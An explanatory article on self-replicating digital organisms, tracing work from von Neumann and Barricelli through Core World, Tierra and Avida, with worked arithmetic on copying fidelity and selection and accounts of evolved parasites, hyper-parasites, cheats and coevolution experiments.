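# Self-replicating programs and digital organisms that evolve under selection

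## What is a digital organism, and when does copying software evolve?

A digital organism is a computer program that copies itself in an environment where the copies can inherit errors and compete for memory or processor time. Researchers have built such environments since about 1990. Two well-known ones are Tierra, which Thomas Ray wrote at the University of Delaware, and Avida, which a group at the California Institute of Technology began in 1993. Biologists use them to run evolution experiments that would take years with bacteria, and engineers use related methods to find programs that are hard to write by hand. These systems also provide a long record of software changing in ways that the people running it did not choose.

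The field borrows most of its vocabulary from biology. A self-replicator is a program that makes a working copy of itself when it runs. Its genome is the sequence of instructions or bytes it passes to its copies, and a mutation is a random change in a genome that later copies inherit. Digital organisms usually run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own instruction set, because random changes tend to break ordinary software. Ofria and Wilke explain in *Avida* that every instruction in Avida's language has a definite effect in any context, so no sequence of instructions is a syntax error. The term "soup" often refers to the shared memory or population in which the copying happens.

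### Three conditions

Copying alone does not make software evolve. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and parents and offspring resemble each other in this respect. Researchers on digital organisms tend to quote a shorter version by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which requires replication, variation and differences in fitness. In both versions, variation has to pass from parent to copy, because selection cannot accumulate differences that are not inherited.

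Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, compared several short versions of these conditions and found counterexamples to each. In one that matters a good deal for software, two types of organism both reproduce by splitting in two, but type A splits after one day and type B after two. Every individual leaves exactly two offspring, so counting offspring shows no difference in fitness. Yet type A multiplies by 2 each day and type B by √2, about 1.41, so after ten days one A has become 1,024 and one B has become 32. Fitness therefore has to mean the rate at which a type leaves copies compared with its competitors, so a program can be fitter just by copying itself faster.

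Godfrey-Smith also does not require variation to be random or copying to meet a fixed standard of accuracy, though people often assume both are necessary. Copying need only be accurate enough that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other members of the population.

Four familiar kinds of copying show what the conditions rule in and out.

A spreadsheet that an office worker sends to a colleague is not a self-replicator, because the worker and the operating system do the copying. The copy is normally exact to the last bit, so there is no variation. If colleagues edit their copies and pass on the versions they like, the spreadsheets start to change by descent, as recipes do, but people still supply both the copying and the changes.

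A computer virus is a self-replicating program that carries the instructions for its own copying. Some viruses spread better than others, but an ordinary virus lacks a source of inherited variation. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) use this difference to distinguish viruses from digital organisms. A virus mutates only if someone directly intervenes, whereas a digital organism mutates without help because its environment copies it imperfectly.

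A genetic algorithm is a standard engineering method in which a program creates random candidate solutions to a problem and scores each one. The program keeps mostly the better ones, varies them by random changes or recombination, and repeats the cycle until one is good enough. All three conditions hold, so the population evolves. But the candidates are passive data copied by the surrounding program, so no mutation can make a candidate better or worse at copying.

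An Avida organism meets the conditions and does its own copying. Its genome, typically 50 to 1,000 instructions long, includes a loop that copies the genome elsewhere in memory, one instruction at a time and with occasional errors. A mutation can break this loop, which ends the line of descent, or speed it up. A finished copy usually replaces another member of the population, so faster copiers crowd out slower ones.

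### Who decides what reproduces

Genetic algorithms and Avida organisms differ in where selection comes from. In a genetic algorithm, an experimenter writes a fitness function, a score that decides which variants the system reproduces. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020) compare this with horse breeding in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Someone who wants a walking robot might score each controller by how far the robot gets before it falls, then breed from the highest scorers. In systems like Avida, nobody sets a target. Programs compete for processor cycles to run their code and for space to store it, and those that leave more copies become more common.

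Godfrey-Smith does not think the distinction between artificial and natural selection matters to biological theory, and the arithmetic of selection is the same in both. The distinction matters more to anyone who wants to control the outcome. A fitness function lets the experimenter state a goal in one place, even if they state it badly. Under open competition, the experimenter can only change the environment and wait to see what evolves.

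Many systems combine scoring with self-copying. Avida can give organisms extra processor time for performing set calculations, but they still have to use that time to copy themselves. An experiment at Google separated scoring from copying more fully. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) filled a soup with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each and tested them on evaluating polynomials. A program that passed was more likely to be paired with a partner (its chance of selection rose from 0.3 to as much as 1), but the system never copied anything, and a program spread only if its own code wrote it over its partner. The first self-replicators to take over used all 32 bytes for copying, and as they spread, the population could solve fewer polynomials. That number recovered only when a more compact copying method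 appeared, which needed a few bytes and left the rest free for arithmetic. The score sped up the change to compact copiers, but it could act only on programs that already reproduced.

### How faithful the copies are

Suppose that a program copies its genome one instruction at a time, and that each instruction comes out wrong with probability u, independently of the rest. A single instruction is then correct with probability 1 − u, and a genome of L instructions is correct throughout with probability

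F = (1 − u)^L

The first program that Ray released into Tierra was 80 instructions long. For L = 80 and u = 0.001, F is 0.999^80, or about 0.92, so about 8 copies in 100 carry at least one mutation. Doubling the length squares the fidelity, so a program of 160 instructions would copy itself perfectly about 85% of the time.

Ofria, Adami and Collier, in *Selective Pressures on Genomes in Molecular Evolution*, use this formula to analyse Avida, where error rates can be much higher. Their populations had genomes fixed at 100 instructions and error rates of 0.5%, 1.0% and 1.5% per copied instruction. According to the formula, about 61%, 37% and 22% of copies were perfect, respectively.

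A population can survive this because many mutations do no damage. If a fraction ν of mutations leaves the rate of replication unchanged, the chance that a copy replicates as fast as its parent is (1 − u + νu)^L. If u is 1%, L is 100 instructions and half of all mutations are harmless, that chance is 61%, while the chance of a perfect copy is 37%.

Fidelity also affects fitness directly. If every mutation were harmful, a program's effective growth rate would be its copying speed multiplied by F. Suppose a variant copies itself 5% faster than its rivals but needs a longer genome. At an error rate of 0.001 per instruction, about 49 extra instructions cancel the gain, because the variant then makes no more error-free copies than its rivals. Short genomes have an advantage because they have fewer places for errors and usually take less time to copy.

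### How a small advantage compounds

Now take a type whose numbers grow 5% more per generation than those of everything else in the soup, and let it start as 1 program in 1,000. The ratio of this type to the rest begins at 1 to 999 and multiplies by 1.05 every generation. The type makes up half the population when the ratio reaches 1 to 1, that is, when

1.05^t = 999, so t = ln 999 / ln 1.05 ≈ 142 generations

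After 47 generations, the type is still only about 1% of the population. It reaches 50% after another 95 generations, and 142 generations later its competitors are down to 1 in 1,000. With an advantage of 1%, the curve has the same shape, but the type takes about 694 generations to reach 50%.

In Avida, 142 generations would take about ten minutes, based on Ofria and Wilke's figure of about 20,000 generations a day for 10,000 organisms on a desktop computer of the time. The 142-generation estimate leaves out luck. A new mutant starts as a single program, and another organism's offspring may overwrite it before it has copied itself, so many useful mutations disappear. Those that survive the first few generations follow the curve fairly closely if their advantage stays constant.

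### Three meanings of "unwanted"

This arithmetic does not depend on what the experimenter hoped for. In these systems, an unwanted trait is an inherited trait that spreads even though the people running the system did not ask for it or tried to exclude it. Not asking for a trait is different from trying to exclude it, and neither means that the trait is harmful.

The weakest of these claims is that nobody asked for the trait. Ray did not ask for the shorter genomes that evolved in Tierra, but he did not ask for any other trait either, because the organisms competed openly without a fitness function. The claim is stronger when there is a fitness function. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 anecdotes from researchers, and one of their categories covers populations that satisfied the fitness function but not its purpose, so the experimenter had technically asked for a trait they did not want.

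Active exclusion is a harder test, because the experimenter has named a trait and set up a way to remove it. Zimmer (2005), writing in the magazine *Discover*, described how Charles Ofria, one of Avida's designers, tried to stop adaptation altogether. Ofria tested every new mutant and killed it if the mutation was beneficial, but the organisms kept adapting. Unlike Tierra's shrinking genomes, a result like this is evidence about the limits of control.

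A trait is harmful if it damages other organisms or the population as a whole, whether or not the experimenter wanted it. Tierra produced parasites, programs that had lost part of their own copying code and used their neighbours' code instead. They harmed their hosts, but Ray had not tried to keep them out, and they made Tierra more appealing as a research system. In Core World, a forerunner of Tierra, the damage was greater because programs copied code into one another until no working self-replicator remained. A trait that an experimenter does try to exclude may do no harm beyond outcompeting its rivals.

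### Instance or simulation

Robert Pennock, a philosopher on the Avida team, told Zimmer that Avida "is not a simulation of evolution; it is an instance of it." The argument is that an Avida population, unlike a weather model, which contains no rain, contains real programs that are copied with real errors, and some leave more copies than others. If evolution is whatever happens when the three conditions hold, regardless of material, then it happens in Avida. *Digital Evolution for Ecology Research* (Dolson and Ofria, 2021) also distinguishes evolutionary simulations, which track the frequencies of traits the programmer defined beforehand, from digital evolution systems, in which the traits themselves arise during the run.

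The argument holds up well for the process of evolution itself but establishes less about biology. *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence* (2007) accepts that Tierra and Avida are instances of evolution and adds that, in another sense, they also simulate organic evolution. Any simulation captures some properties of its target and omits others, and which omissions matter depends on the purpose of the inquiry.

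Biologists have pointed to many things that digital organisms leave out, and O'Neill (2003) collected their reactions in *Digital Evolution*. Francisco Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, objected that computers return only what people put into them. That seems too strong, because the results have often surprised the people who wrote the software. Paul Rainey, who studies evolving bacteria, complained more specifically that Avida captured none of the shifting ecological interactions that drive selection in his cultures. Ray himself agreed that digital evolution could not explain why the dinosaurs died out or predict the next emerging disease.

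Dolson and Ofria concede that digital organisms are generally a poor model of any specific system on Earth. They value them because all known life shares an ancestry, so a pattern that appears in both living things and unrelated software is less likely to be an accident of that ancestry. Parke (2014) argues in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege* that calling a study an "experiment" or a "simulation" does not, in general, determine how widely its result applies. That depends, case by case, on whether the system studied and the system of interest share the features that produced the result.

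Mutation rate is one such feature. Lenski and colleagues found that some complex functions in Avida evolved through a mutation that was harmful at first and became useful only in combination with the next one. Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution*, worked out how often such pairs should occur. A harmful mutation that arises at rate μ₁ and lowers fitness by a fraction s lasts for about 1/s generations. The second mutation, which arises at rate μ₂, must occur within that time, so pairs accumulate at a rate of about μ₁μ₂/s. The Avida experiment used a mutation rate of 0.0025 per instruction, which is high compared with most living things. Lowering both rates a thousandfold would make the pairs a million times rarer. Barton and Zuidema mention biological cases, such as paired bases in RNA, where a change in one soon brings a compensating change in the other. Evolution can therefore take this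 route in nature too, but the Avida results don't show how often it does.

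## Why did the first self-copying programs die out, and what made Tierra work?

In the 1940s, before anyone had written a self-copying program, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build a complete copy of itself. If the machine works from a description of itself, its offspring needs that description too, so the description would have to contain a description of itself, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this by using one description in two ways. The machine first follows it as instructions to build the offspring, then copies it symbol by symbol, without interpreting it, and attaches the copy. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) note in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* that he drew this distinction before anyone knew the structure of DNA, which cells also both read and copy. The scheme makes evolution possible, because an offspring that receives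 a miscopied description will build its own offspring from it and pass the error on.

Von Neumann worked out the design in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change state at the same time, each according to its own state and those of its neighbours. His two-dimensional grid had 29 possible states per cell, and his machine could carry out any computation and build any pattern from a description on a tape. Cotler and colleagues proved that a system can run every computation without being able to support self-replication. In their one-dimensional example, small computers can each run any program, but they halt if they meet or if one enters a cell that another has marked. No computer can pass information to another, so none can make a working copy. A self-replicator must be able to write outside itself, though much of the trouble in later systems came from allowing too much such writing.

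### Barricelli's numbers

The first evolution experiments on a computer used numbers instead of programs. According to Dyson, in *Barricelli's Universe*, the mathematical biologist Nils Aall Barricelli seeded the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton on 3 March 1953 with random numbers drawn from shuffled playing cards. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules and repeats some of the experiments. The world was a row of 512 cells, each empty or holding a number. In every generation a 5 moved five cells to the right, and negative numbers moved left. If the 5 landed where a 3 had been in the previous generation, it also left a copy three cells to the right of its starting point. A number could therefore copy itself only when other numbers were nearby. When two numbers landed on the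 same cell, a further rule might replace them with their sum or remove both, which supplied the mutations.

Barricelli wanted to show that reproduction and mutation were not enough to start evolution like that of living things. *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes* (Barricelli, 2026), a translation of the paper that reported these runs, proposes symbiosis between genes as the missing principle. In these runs, groups of numbers began to reproduce as units. Some repaired damage to themselves, and others were parasites that could multiply only beside a host. In a passage on the Institute for Advanced Study's *Nils A. Barricelli* page, the physicist Freeman Dyson adds that a dominant type could stay unchanged for many generations and then suddenly give way to another.

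However, evolution eventually stalled in worlds with the same collision rule everywhere, and it lasted longer when different patches had different rules. The numbers also did nothing except reproduce. Barricelli later used a simple game to decide which of the groups competing for a cell would reproduce. Each group's numbers encoded its strategy, and the groups' play improved. But the numbers never executed code. The rules of the world copied them, so they were not self-replicators in the sense that later programs were.

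### Core War and its mutating version

In the game Core War, programs copy themselves by running their own instructions. According to *CORE WARS/COREWARS*, A. K. Dewdney popularised it in the 1980s, about twenty years after Victor Vyssotsky, Robert Morris and Doug McIlroy played a forerunner called Darwin at Bell Labs. In Dewdney's version, the memory is a ring of 8,000 addresses. Two programs start at random positions at least 1,000 addresses apart, and a simulator executes one instruction from each in turn. A program loses when the simulator cannot execute its next instruction. If both are still running when time is up, the game is a draw.

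In Core War, either program may write anywhere in memory. The simplest program, Imp, is a single instruction that copies itself to the next address. Execution then continues from that copy, so Imp moves through memory, overwriting whatever is there. Another program, Dwarf, has four lines and writes a zero, which cannot run, to every fifth address. If Imp reaches Dwarf first, it usually overwrites part of Dwarf's code. Dwarf's jump then lands on a copy of Imp's instruction, and Dwarf becomes a second Imp. Copies in Core War are exact, so the programs do not evolve by themselves, although researchers have since used language models to write and vary them.

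Steen Rasmussen and colleagues in Denmark and at Los Alamos added the missing errors. Their system, first called VENUS and later Core World, kept the ten basic instructions of Core War's language, Redcode. In *Core-Evolution*, Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues (1989) made its copying instruction, MOV, unreliable. Whenever a program executed MOV, the copied instruction had a fixed chance of changing into any of the ten, with random operands (the numbers that tell an instruction which addresses to act on). Up to 220 pointers marked where execution was under way. The SPL instruction created an extra pointer, and a pointer disappeared when it reached a data statement. A typical run executed about 22 million instructions and took twelve hours.

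The group seeded some runs with a self-replicator of eight instructions. It multiplied at first, but mutations soon broke its descendants, and some of the broken copies became loops that copied a single instruction over and over. These loops overwrote more and more memory until most of them had disappeared too. The group's other hand-written programs, and programs from Core War contests, also died out, and the mutation rate affected how many generations they lasted.

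In some runs, a mixture of MOV and SPL instructions took over. The MOVs mostly copied MOVs and SPLs, and the SPLs passed execution to both. In one run, more than 800 of each filled over a third of the memory. The mixture spread and recovered from mutations, but it never made a true copy of itself. In another run, 2,859 of the 3,584 addresses ended up holding a comparison instruction.

Rasmussen and colleagues counted the mixture as a success. They had set out to find cooperative structures, and they proposed scoring them by the product

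n(k − 1)β

where n is the number of instructions that interact, k is the number of different kinds, and β is the share of possible disturbances that leave the structure working. The original self-replicator scored close to zero, because any change to its code stopped it from copying, while the mixture scored highly. That is a reasonable way to rank robust structures. But if the aim is a population of self-replicators that pass on mutations, nothing of the kind was left.

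### Why ordinary code breaks

Rasmussen and colleagues attribute the extinction of the first self-copying programs largely to brittleness. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray calls a machine language brittle when virtually none of its possible programs work, so that a random change almost always breaks a program.

The operands are a large part of the problem. Redcode appears to have only ten instructions, but Ray counts about 10^11 by treating each possible number and way of using it as a separate instruction. A processor with 32-bit instructions has 2^32 of them, about 4.3 billion. A mutation therefore has an enormous range of possible results, most of which make no sense where they occur.

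Jumps that specify an exact distance also break easily. Suppose a loop ends with an instruction to jump back seven addresses. If a mutation changes the seven, the program jumps to an arbitrary address. If a copying error inserts an extra instruction inside the loop, the jump still goes back seven addresses, but lands one address too late and skips the first step.

Making every instruction legal does not solve this. Mutations in VENUS always produced one of the ten legal instructions, and the programs still broke.

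### The parts of Tierra

Ray kept the shared memory but designed a new virtual computer around it, partly so that the organisms could not run anywhere else. Its language has 32 instructions, none of which contains a number. Each instruction takes five bits, and all 32 five-bit patterns are valid, so flipping a bit always gives another valid instruction. Programs build numbers in a register, a small store inside the processor. To make 4, a program sets the register to zero, flips the lowest bit to get 1, and shifts the bits left twice. Ray chose 32 instructions because that is about the size of the genetic code, in which 64 codons specify 20 amino acids.

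Jumps in Tierra locate their targets by pattern instead of distance. Two of the instructions, nop_0 and nop_1, do nothing when executed and serve as labels. If a jump is followed by the pattern 0 0 0 1, the processor searches outwards in both directions for the nearest 1 1 1 0, the complementary pattern, and continues from the end of it. The jump still works if its target moves a few places. If there is no match within a set distance, usually 200 to 400 instructions, the processor ignores the jump and records an error.

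Labels can mutate too. Four of the five single-bit changes to a nop_0 turn it into an instruction that is not a label, and the fifth turns it into a nop_1. A changed label can direct a program to another piece of working code, and some new ways of reproducing in Tierra began like this.

Tierra protects memory to prevent the overwriting that ruined Core World. An organism can write only in its own block of memory and, while reproducing, in a second block that it requests from the operating system to hold its copy. After it divides, it can no longer alter its daughter. Organisms can still read and execute each other's code, which parasites later exploited.

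Tierra also ties processor time more closely to reproduction. In VENUS, a patch of code could get more execution by running SPL without copying anything. In Tierra, a new processor appears only when an organism divides. The operating system gives each organism a short turn, and the experimenter chooses how the length of the turn depends on genome length L:

instructions per turn = c × L^p

When p is 1, large and small organisms execute their genomes at the same rate. A higher p favours large organisms, and a lower p favours small ones, as when p is 0 and all organisms get equal turns.

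VENUS also accumulated programs that had stopped doing anything. In one run, 212 of the 220 pointers got stuck on instructions that jumped to themselves. In Tierra, a routine called the reaper begins killing organisms when memory is about 80% full. New organisms join the bottom of a queue, and the reaper kills the one at the top. An organism moves up one place when it makes an error, unless the one ahead has made more errors, and it can move down one place by successfully executing either of two difficult instructions. Faulty programs therefore tend to die early, and the risk of death generally rises with age. The reaper frees a dead organism's memory, but the code stays there until something overwrites it.

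Mutations come from three sources. As an organism copies its genome, the system flips about one bit per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. It also flips random bits throughout the soup, about one for every 10,000 instructions executed. In a full soup, these flips hit about 4% of organisms in the time each takes to reproduce once. Finally, instructions sometimes give slightly wrong results, so an instruction that should add one to a register may add two or nothing.

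Ray tested eight mutation rates, each half the previous one. At the two highest, where mutations affected all or half of the organisms in each generation, the population often died out. Even with robust code and protected memory, there was a limit to how many errors a lineage could survive.

It is not clear how much each part of Tierra's design matters. Ray got it to work at the first attempt and acknowledged that he did not know which features were essential. Tierra differs from VENUS in both its language and its memory protection, so comparing the two cannot separate the effects of these changes. Running Redcode programs in protected memory, and Tierra's language without protection, would help to do so. Over several days, Tierra saved 7,399 different self-replicating genomes of exactly 80 instructions, so many different programs of that length can copy themselves. But selection had already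 filtered these genomes, so they do not show what share of random changes is harmless.

### One reproduction, step by step

Ray wrote the first organism, the ancestor, to debug the simulator, and gave it only the ability to copy itself. Forty-eight of its 80 instructions are no-operations, which form twelve labels of four instructions each.

The ancestor first measures itself by searching backwards for the label at its start and forwards for the label at its end, then subtracting one address from the other to get its length, 80. It then allocates a block of memory of that size and calls its copying routine. The routine copies one instruction, reduces a counter by one, moves the source and destination addresses forward, and repeats until the counter reaches zero. The ancestor then divides, and the daughter gets its own processor and starts running from its first instruction.

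The counts below follow from Ray's listing of the program.

| Step | Instructions executed |
|---|---|
| Measure itself | 27 |
| Reserve memory and enter the copying routine | 9 |
| Copy the first 79 instructions, at 10 each | 790 |
| Copy the last instruction and leave the loop | 4 |
| Return from the routine and divide | 9 |
| **Total** | **839** |

Copying takes up almost 95% of the work. Four of the ten instructions in each pass of the copy loop are no-operations from a label, so there is plenty of room for a faster version. After its first division, the ancestor does not measure itself again. This saves 27 instructions but requires one extra jump to get back to the memory request, so every later copy takes 813 instructions.

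The ancestor's 80 instructions are both the program that the processor runs and the data that the copying loop copies. The ancestor has no separate description of itself, unlike von Neumann's machine. Ray compares his organisms to early life based on RNA, in which one kind of molecule may have both carried the genetic information and done the chemical work.

A run starts with one ancestor in a soup of about 60,000 instructions. After about 400,000 instructions have been executed, the ancestor has about 375 descendants and the soup is 80% full. Adults take up 30,000 of the 48,000 occupied places, and they have reserved most of the rest for unfinished daughters. From then on, the reaper has to kill organisms to make room for new ones, and at first most organisms reproduce only once before they die.

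## How did parasites and cheats arise from a program that only copied itself?

Tierra's ancestor had no code for interacting with other programs, yet parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. Ray traced one parasite to a single flipped bit.

### One flipped bit

The ancestor measures itself by finding two labels, 1 1 1 1 at its start and 1 1 1 0 at its end. A third label, 1 1 0 0, marks the copying routine in between. The third symbol of that label is instruction 42, counting from zero. If a mutation flips the instruction's lowest bit, the label becomes 1 1 1 0, the same as the one at the end.

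When the mutant searches forward for its end, it stops at the altered label. It adds one place for a spacer instruction, as the ancestor does, and gets a length of 45 instead of 80. It reserves 45 places for its daughter and copies instructions 0 to 44. The copying routine runs from instruction 40 to 74, so the daughter receives little of the routine beyond its label.

The daughter cannot reproduce alone. It can measure itself and reserve memory, but its call to the copying routine fails because the processor searches for the pattern 1 1 0 0, which the daughter's genome no longer contains.

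In a crowded soup the same call often succeeds, because another organism's copying routine lies within the search limit. The parasite's processor jumps to that routine and runs it. The routine uses the address and length in the processor's registers, which still describe the parasite, so it copies the parasite. It then returns control to the parasite, which divides. The original mutant also depends on a neighbour, because the flipped bit removed the label that its own call needs.

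The parasite runs the borrowed code on its own processor, so the neighbour, or host, loses no processor time and suffers only from competition for space. If each step takes the parasite as long as it takes the ancestor, the parasite makes its first copy in 489 instructions instead of the ancestor's 839, which is a large advantage when all organisms get turns of equal length.

As parasites replace hosts, more of them end up too far from a working copying routine. Their calls fail, the reaper kills them, and the hosts recover. When Ray switched off mutation and ran the two types together, their numbers rose and fell in repeating cycles, like those of predators and prey in simple ecological models.

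### Resistance, capture and cheating

Some hosts of 79 instructions resisted the parasite. When Ray placed one parasite between two copies of such a host, the parasite reproduced a little before dying out. In the same test with the ancestor, both the ancestor and the parasite persisted. Populations dominated by 79-instruction hosts could keep parasites out for long periods, although new parasites kept arising.

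Parasites of 51 instructions occasionally overcame the hosts' resistance. The one Ray examined descended directly from the 45-instruction parasite, with seven instructions of unknown origin in place of instruction 39. It coexisted with the resistant host, while fourteen other parasites of the same length failed to invade. Ray inferred from these tests that the parasite could evade the resistance, but he did not explain how the hosts resisted or what the seven instructions did.

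He did explain how hyper-parasites, programs that exploit parasites, worked. His example had 80 instructions, 19 of them different from the ancestor's. Its copying routine jumped to the hyper-parasite's own reproduction loop instead of returning to the program that called it, so a parasite that borrowed the routine lost control of its processor. Unlike the ancestor, the hyper-parasite also measured itself again after every copy. When the captured processor ran this code, it stored the hyper-parasite's location and length in its registers, and from then on it made copies of the hyper-parasite.

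Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct and left a population of closely related programs. Programs 61 instructions long then took over, and these could reproduce only in groups. To begin another copy, each had to jump back to the measuring code at the start of its genome, but the label it searched for was at the end. If a similar program lay just before it in memory, the search found the label at the end of that neighbour. Execution then continued past the neighbour's end into the start of the program that had made the jump. Without a similar neighbour, the jump failed.

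Ray thought this arrangement spread because it allowed shorter genomes. The group-living programs were 24% shorter than the ancestor, partly because they had cut their labels from four symbols to three. That left only eight possible labels, and using a neighbour's labels eased the shortage. Ray called this cooperation, but the neighbour lost very little, since it needed the label anyway and another program's processor did the work.

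Cheats, which were 27 instructions long, eventually invaded these groups. A cheat sat between two group-living programs and caught the processor as it passed from one to the other. It loaded its own location and length into the registers, then sent the processor to a point after the second program's measuring code. The second program's copying routine therefore copied the cheat. The sequence from parasites to cheats took about a billion executed instructions.

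Ray had programmed none of these behaviours, but his design allowed them, and its rules for memory access largely determined how easily parasites could arise. Taylor (1999), in *From Artificial Evolution to Artificial Life*, argues that the parasites are less surprising given that Tierra's jumps can lead into a neighbour's code. Taylor's own system, Cosmos, stopped programs from reading their neighbours' code, which made it much harder for parasites to evolve.

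### Faster ways to copy

Evolution also shortened the copying program. In runs that favoured small genomes, the smallest self-replicator had 22 instructions and executed 146 instructions to make its first copy, while the ancestor executed 839. This 5.75-fold improvement evolved within a few hours on Ray's computer. Most of it came from having less to copy, since the genome was 3.6 times shorter. The rest came from executing about 6.6 instructions for each one copied, down from 10.5.

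The 22-instruction program used labels one symbol long. It also stored its starting address where a return instruction would find it, so the same instruction could return from a routine or send the program back to its beginning. In other runs with the same settings, programs shrank to 27 or 30 instructions and got no shorter, however long the runs continued. Ray concluded that these programs had reached designs that small changes could not improve, even though better designs existed.

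In a run of 15 billion instructions, a technique evolved that human programmers call unrolling a loop. The ancestor's loop checked whether it had finished and jumped back after every instruction it copied. The evolved loop did this only once for every three instructions it copied. It executed 18 instructions to copy those three, or six each, compared with the ancestor's ten.

The same program also obtained twice its normal share of processor time. In that run, the length of an organism's turn depended on its size, which Tierra measured by how much memory it held. The genome was only 36 instructions long, but the program doubled this figure before requesting memory for a daughter. Each daughter was born with room for 72 instructions, twice what it needed, and received turns twice as long. The copy loop had to count down twice for each instruction copied, because its counter now started at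 72. This made the loop slower, but the extra processor time more than made up for it. Ray's rule was meant to stop size from affecting how often a program's instructions ran, but it also counted memory that the program did not use.

### Do parasites harm a population?

Parasites compete with their hosts, but they can also prevent one host from crowding out the rest. Ray started a soup with hosts of 20 lengths and no mutation. After 30 million instructions, only the eight shortest remained. When he repeated the run with the 45-instruction parasite, 16 lengths survived, including the parasite's. He compared the parasite to a keystone species, one on which much of an ecosystem's diversity depends. He described only one run of each kind, so luck may account for part of the difference.

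Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) ran a much larger test in Avida, described in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*. Luis Zaman added the parasites to Avida, according to an overview of the system by the International Society for Artificial Life (ISAL), whereas Tierra's parasites evolved from hosts. Avida's parasites run inside a host and use its processor time.

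In this experiment, hosts obtained the resources they needed to reproduce by performing any of nine logic functions. A parasite could infect a host if the two shared at least one function, and it then took 80% of the host's processor cycles. The group measured a function's complexity by the number of NAND operations it required, because NAND was the only logic operation built into Avida's language. The number ranged from one for the simplest functions to five for EQU, which compares two numbers bit by bit and marks where they agree. Hosts earned no extra resources for performing harder functions.

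Every run began with a host that could perform only NOT, one of the two simplest functions. The main comparison used 50 runs with parasites and 50 without. Each run lasted 500,000 updates. An update is the time in which an organism executes 30 instructions on average. Further treatments changed what the parasites could do.

| Parasites in the run | Complexity of the hosts' functions |
|---|---|
| None | Rose slightly; EQU evolved in 0 of 50 runs |
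| Evolving alongside the hosts | Highest; EQU evolved in 17 of 50 runs |
| Evolving, then removed halfway | Fell, but stayed above runs that never had parasites |
| A fixed mixture from halfway through an earlier run | Above no parasites, below coevolution |
| A replay of the changes in an earlier run | Above no parasites, below coevolution |

According to Zaman and colleagues, an arms race in which each harder function gives better protection is not a sufficient explanation, because a parasite that performs EQU infects an EQU host just as easily as a NOT parasite infects a NOT host. In principle, hosts could have switched back and forth between two simple functions for ever.

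Parasites kept their old abilities, so a host that returned to a function its ancestors had used was still vulnerable. Individual parasites often performed four or five functions, while most hosts performed one. A host's best escape was a function that few parasites had, and as the runs went on, those were increasingly the complex ones.

To test this explanation, the group removed the populations. They picked one host mutant that resisted the current parasite, then one parasite mutant that could infect that host, and repeated this for up to 50 rounds. With only one parasite at a time, keeping the ability to infect earlier hosts brought little benefit. The hosts ended up no more complex than hosts that had evolved without parasites.

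In hosts that had coevolved with parasites, mutations that swapped one function for another in a single step were also more than ten times as common as in hosts that had evolved without parasites. Lineages whose genomes made such mutations likely could escape infection faster, so selection indirectly favoured those genomes.

Parasites made the hosts more complex by making simple functions dangerous to perform, but the extra complexity was not necessarily good for the hosts. An infected host still lost most of its processor time, and complexity declined once the experimenters removed the parasites.

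The damage to a whole community can also vary widely. Strona, Bradshaw and colleagues (2023), in *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities*, took parasites from earlier points in Avida runs and released them into later stages of the same communities. They compared each invaded community with an identical one left alone. On average, the number of host types fell by only 0.3% in the period after the invasion. But 3.1% of the invaders founded lineages that lasted at least 50,000 updates, and these reduced the number of host types in 89.5% of cases, by 4.1% on average and by 31.9% in the worst case. The largest gain across all the invasions was 12%. Because the overall average includes many harmless parasites, it would be a poor guide to the risk from the next one.

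### Cheating on relatives

Tierra's group-living programs gave up almost nothing to help one another, but some Avida experiments have studied help that kills the helper. In *Suicidal selection*, Vostinar, Goldsby and Ofria (2019) found that organisms could evolve to destroy themselves solely because this benefited their relatives. Giving resources to nearby relatives brought a larger benefit than injuring unrelated competitors, but it worked under a narrower range of rules for deciding who counted as a relative.

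Cheats can exploit such help, which is meant for relatives. Goings and colleagues (2004) studied these cheats in Avida in *Kin-Selection: The Rise and Fall of Kin-Cheaters*. Kin selection theory gives reasons to expect both the rise and the fall. A mutation that removes the helping behaviour leaves the rest of the genome almost unchanged, so relatives may still treat the mutant as kin. The mutant then receives help without giving any, and its type spreads.

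If offspring stay near their parents, though, the mutant's descendants soon have mostly cheats for neighbours. They get less and less help, and groups that still contain helpers can outgrow them. When offspring scatter across the population, cheats keep meeting helpers, so this limit is weaker. How well cheats do therefore depends on where copies end up and on how relatives recognise one another.

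### Why did Tierra run out of novelty?

Ray had hoped that Tierra would produce something like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago, but he acknowledged that it fell far short. In his longest runs without selection for size, genome lengths stayed in the eighties for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Within another one or two million instructions, they jumped to about 400 to 800. The dominant lengths kept changing after that, but the populations stayed within that range.

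Ray later built a networked version in which programs could move between computers around the world. He and his colleagues wanted to evolve programs that divided their work, with some processes copying the genome and others doing tasks such as sensing the environment. Taylor describes these attempts as largely unsuccessful up to 1998. The best result began with a program written by the researchers, which had two processes for reproduction and eight for sensing. Evolution preserved this division of labour instead of stripping the program down to its copying code, but the team had to add new kinds of mutation and a way of recombining genomes to achieve this.

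Christoph Adami, one of Avida's creators, blames Tierra's environment. In his book *The Evolution of Biological Information*, as quoted by Science and Culture Today, he writes that the programs' world was "devoid of anything they could take advantage of". Once the programs had become good at copying themselves and exploiting their neighbours, they had little else to do. Avida gave its programs more to do by rewarding calculations.

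Taylor does not think that external rewards solve the problem, because they set programs a fixed task. He looks instead at what organisms can do to one another. In Tierra, they compete for space but not for material. A program creates each new instruction from nothing when it copies itself, so it never needs to take material from a neighbour or protect its own. Tierra also fixes the basic structure of every organism in advance. Ray had suggested conserving instructions, so that programs would have to collect the parts for their copies, but as of 1999 Taylor knew of nobody who had tried it.

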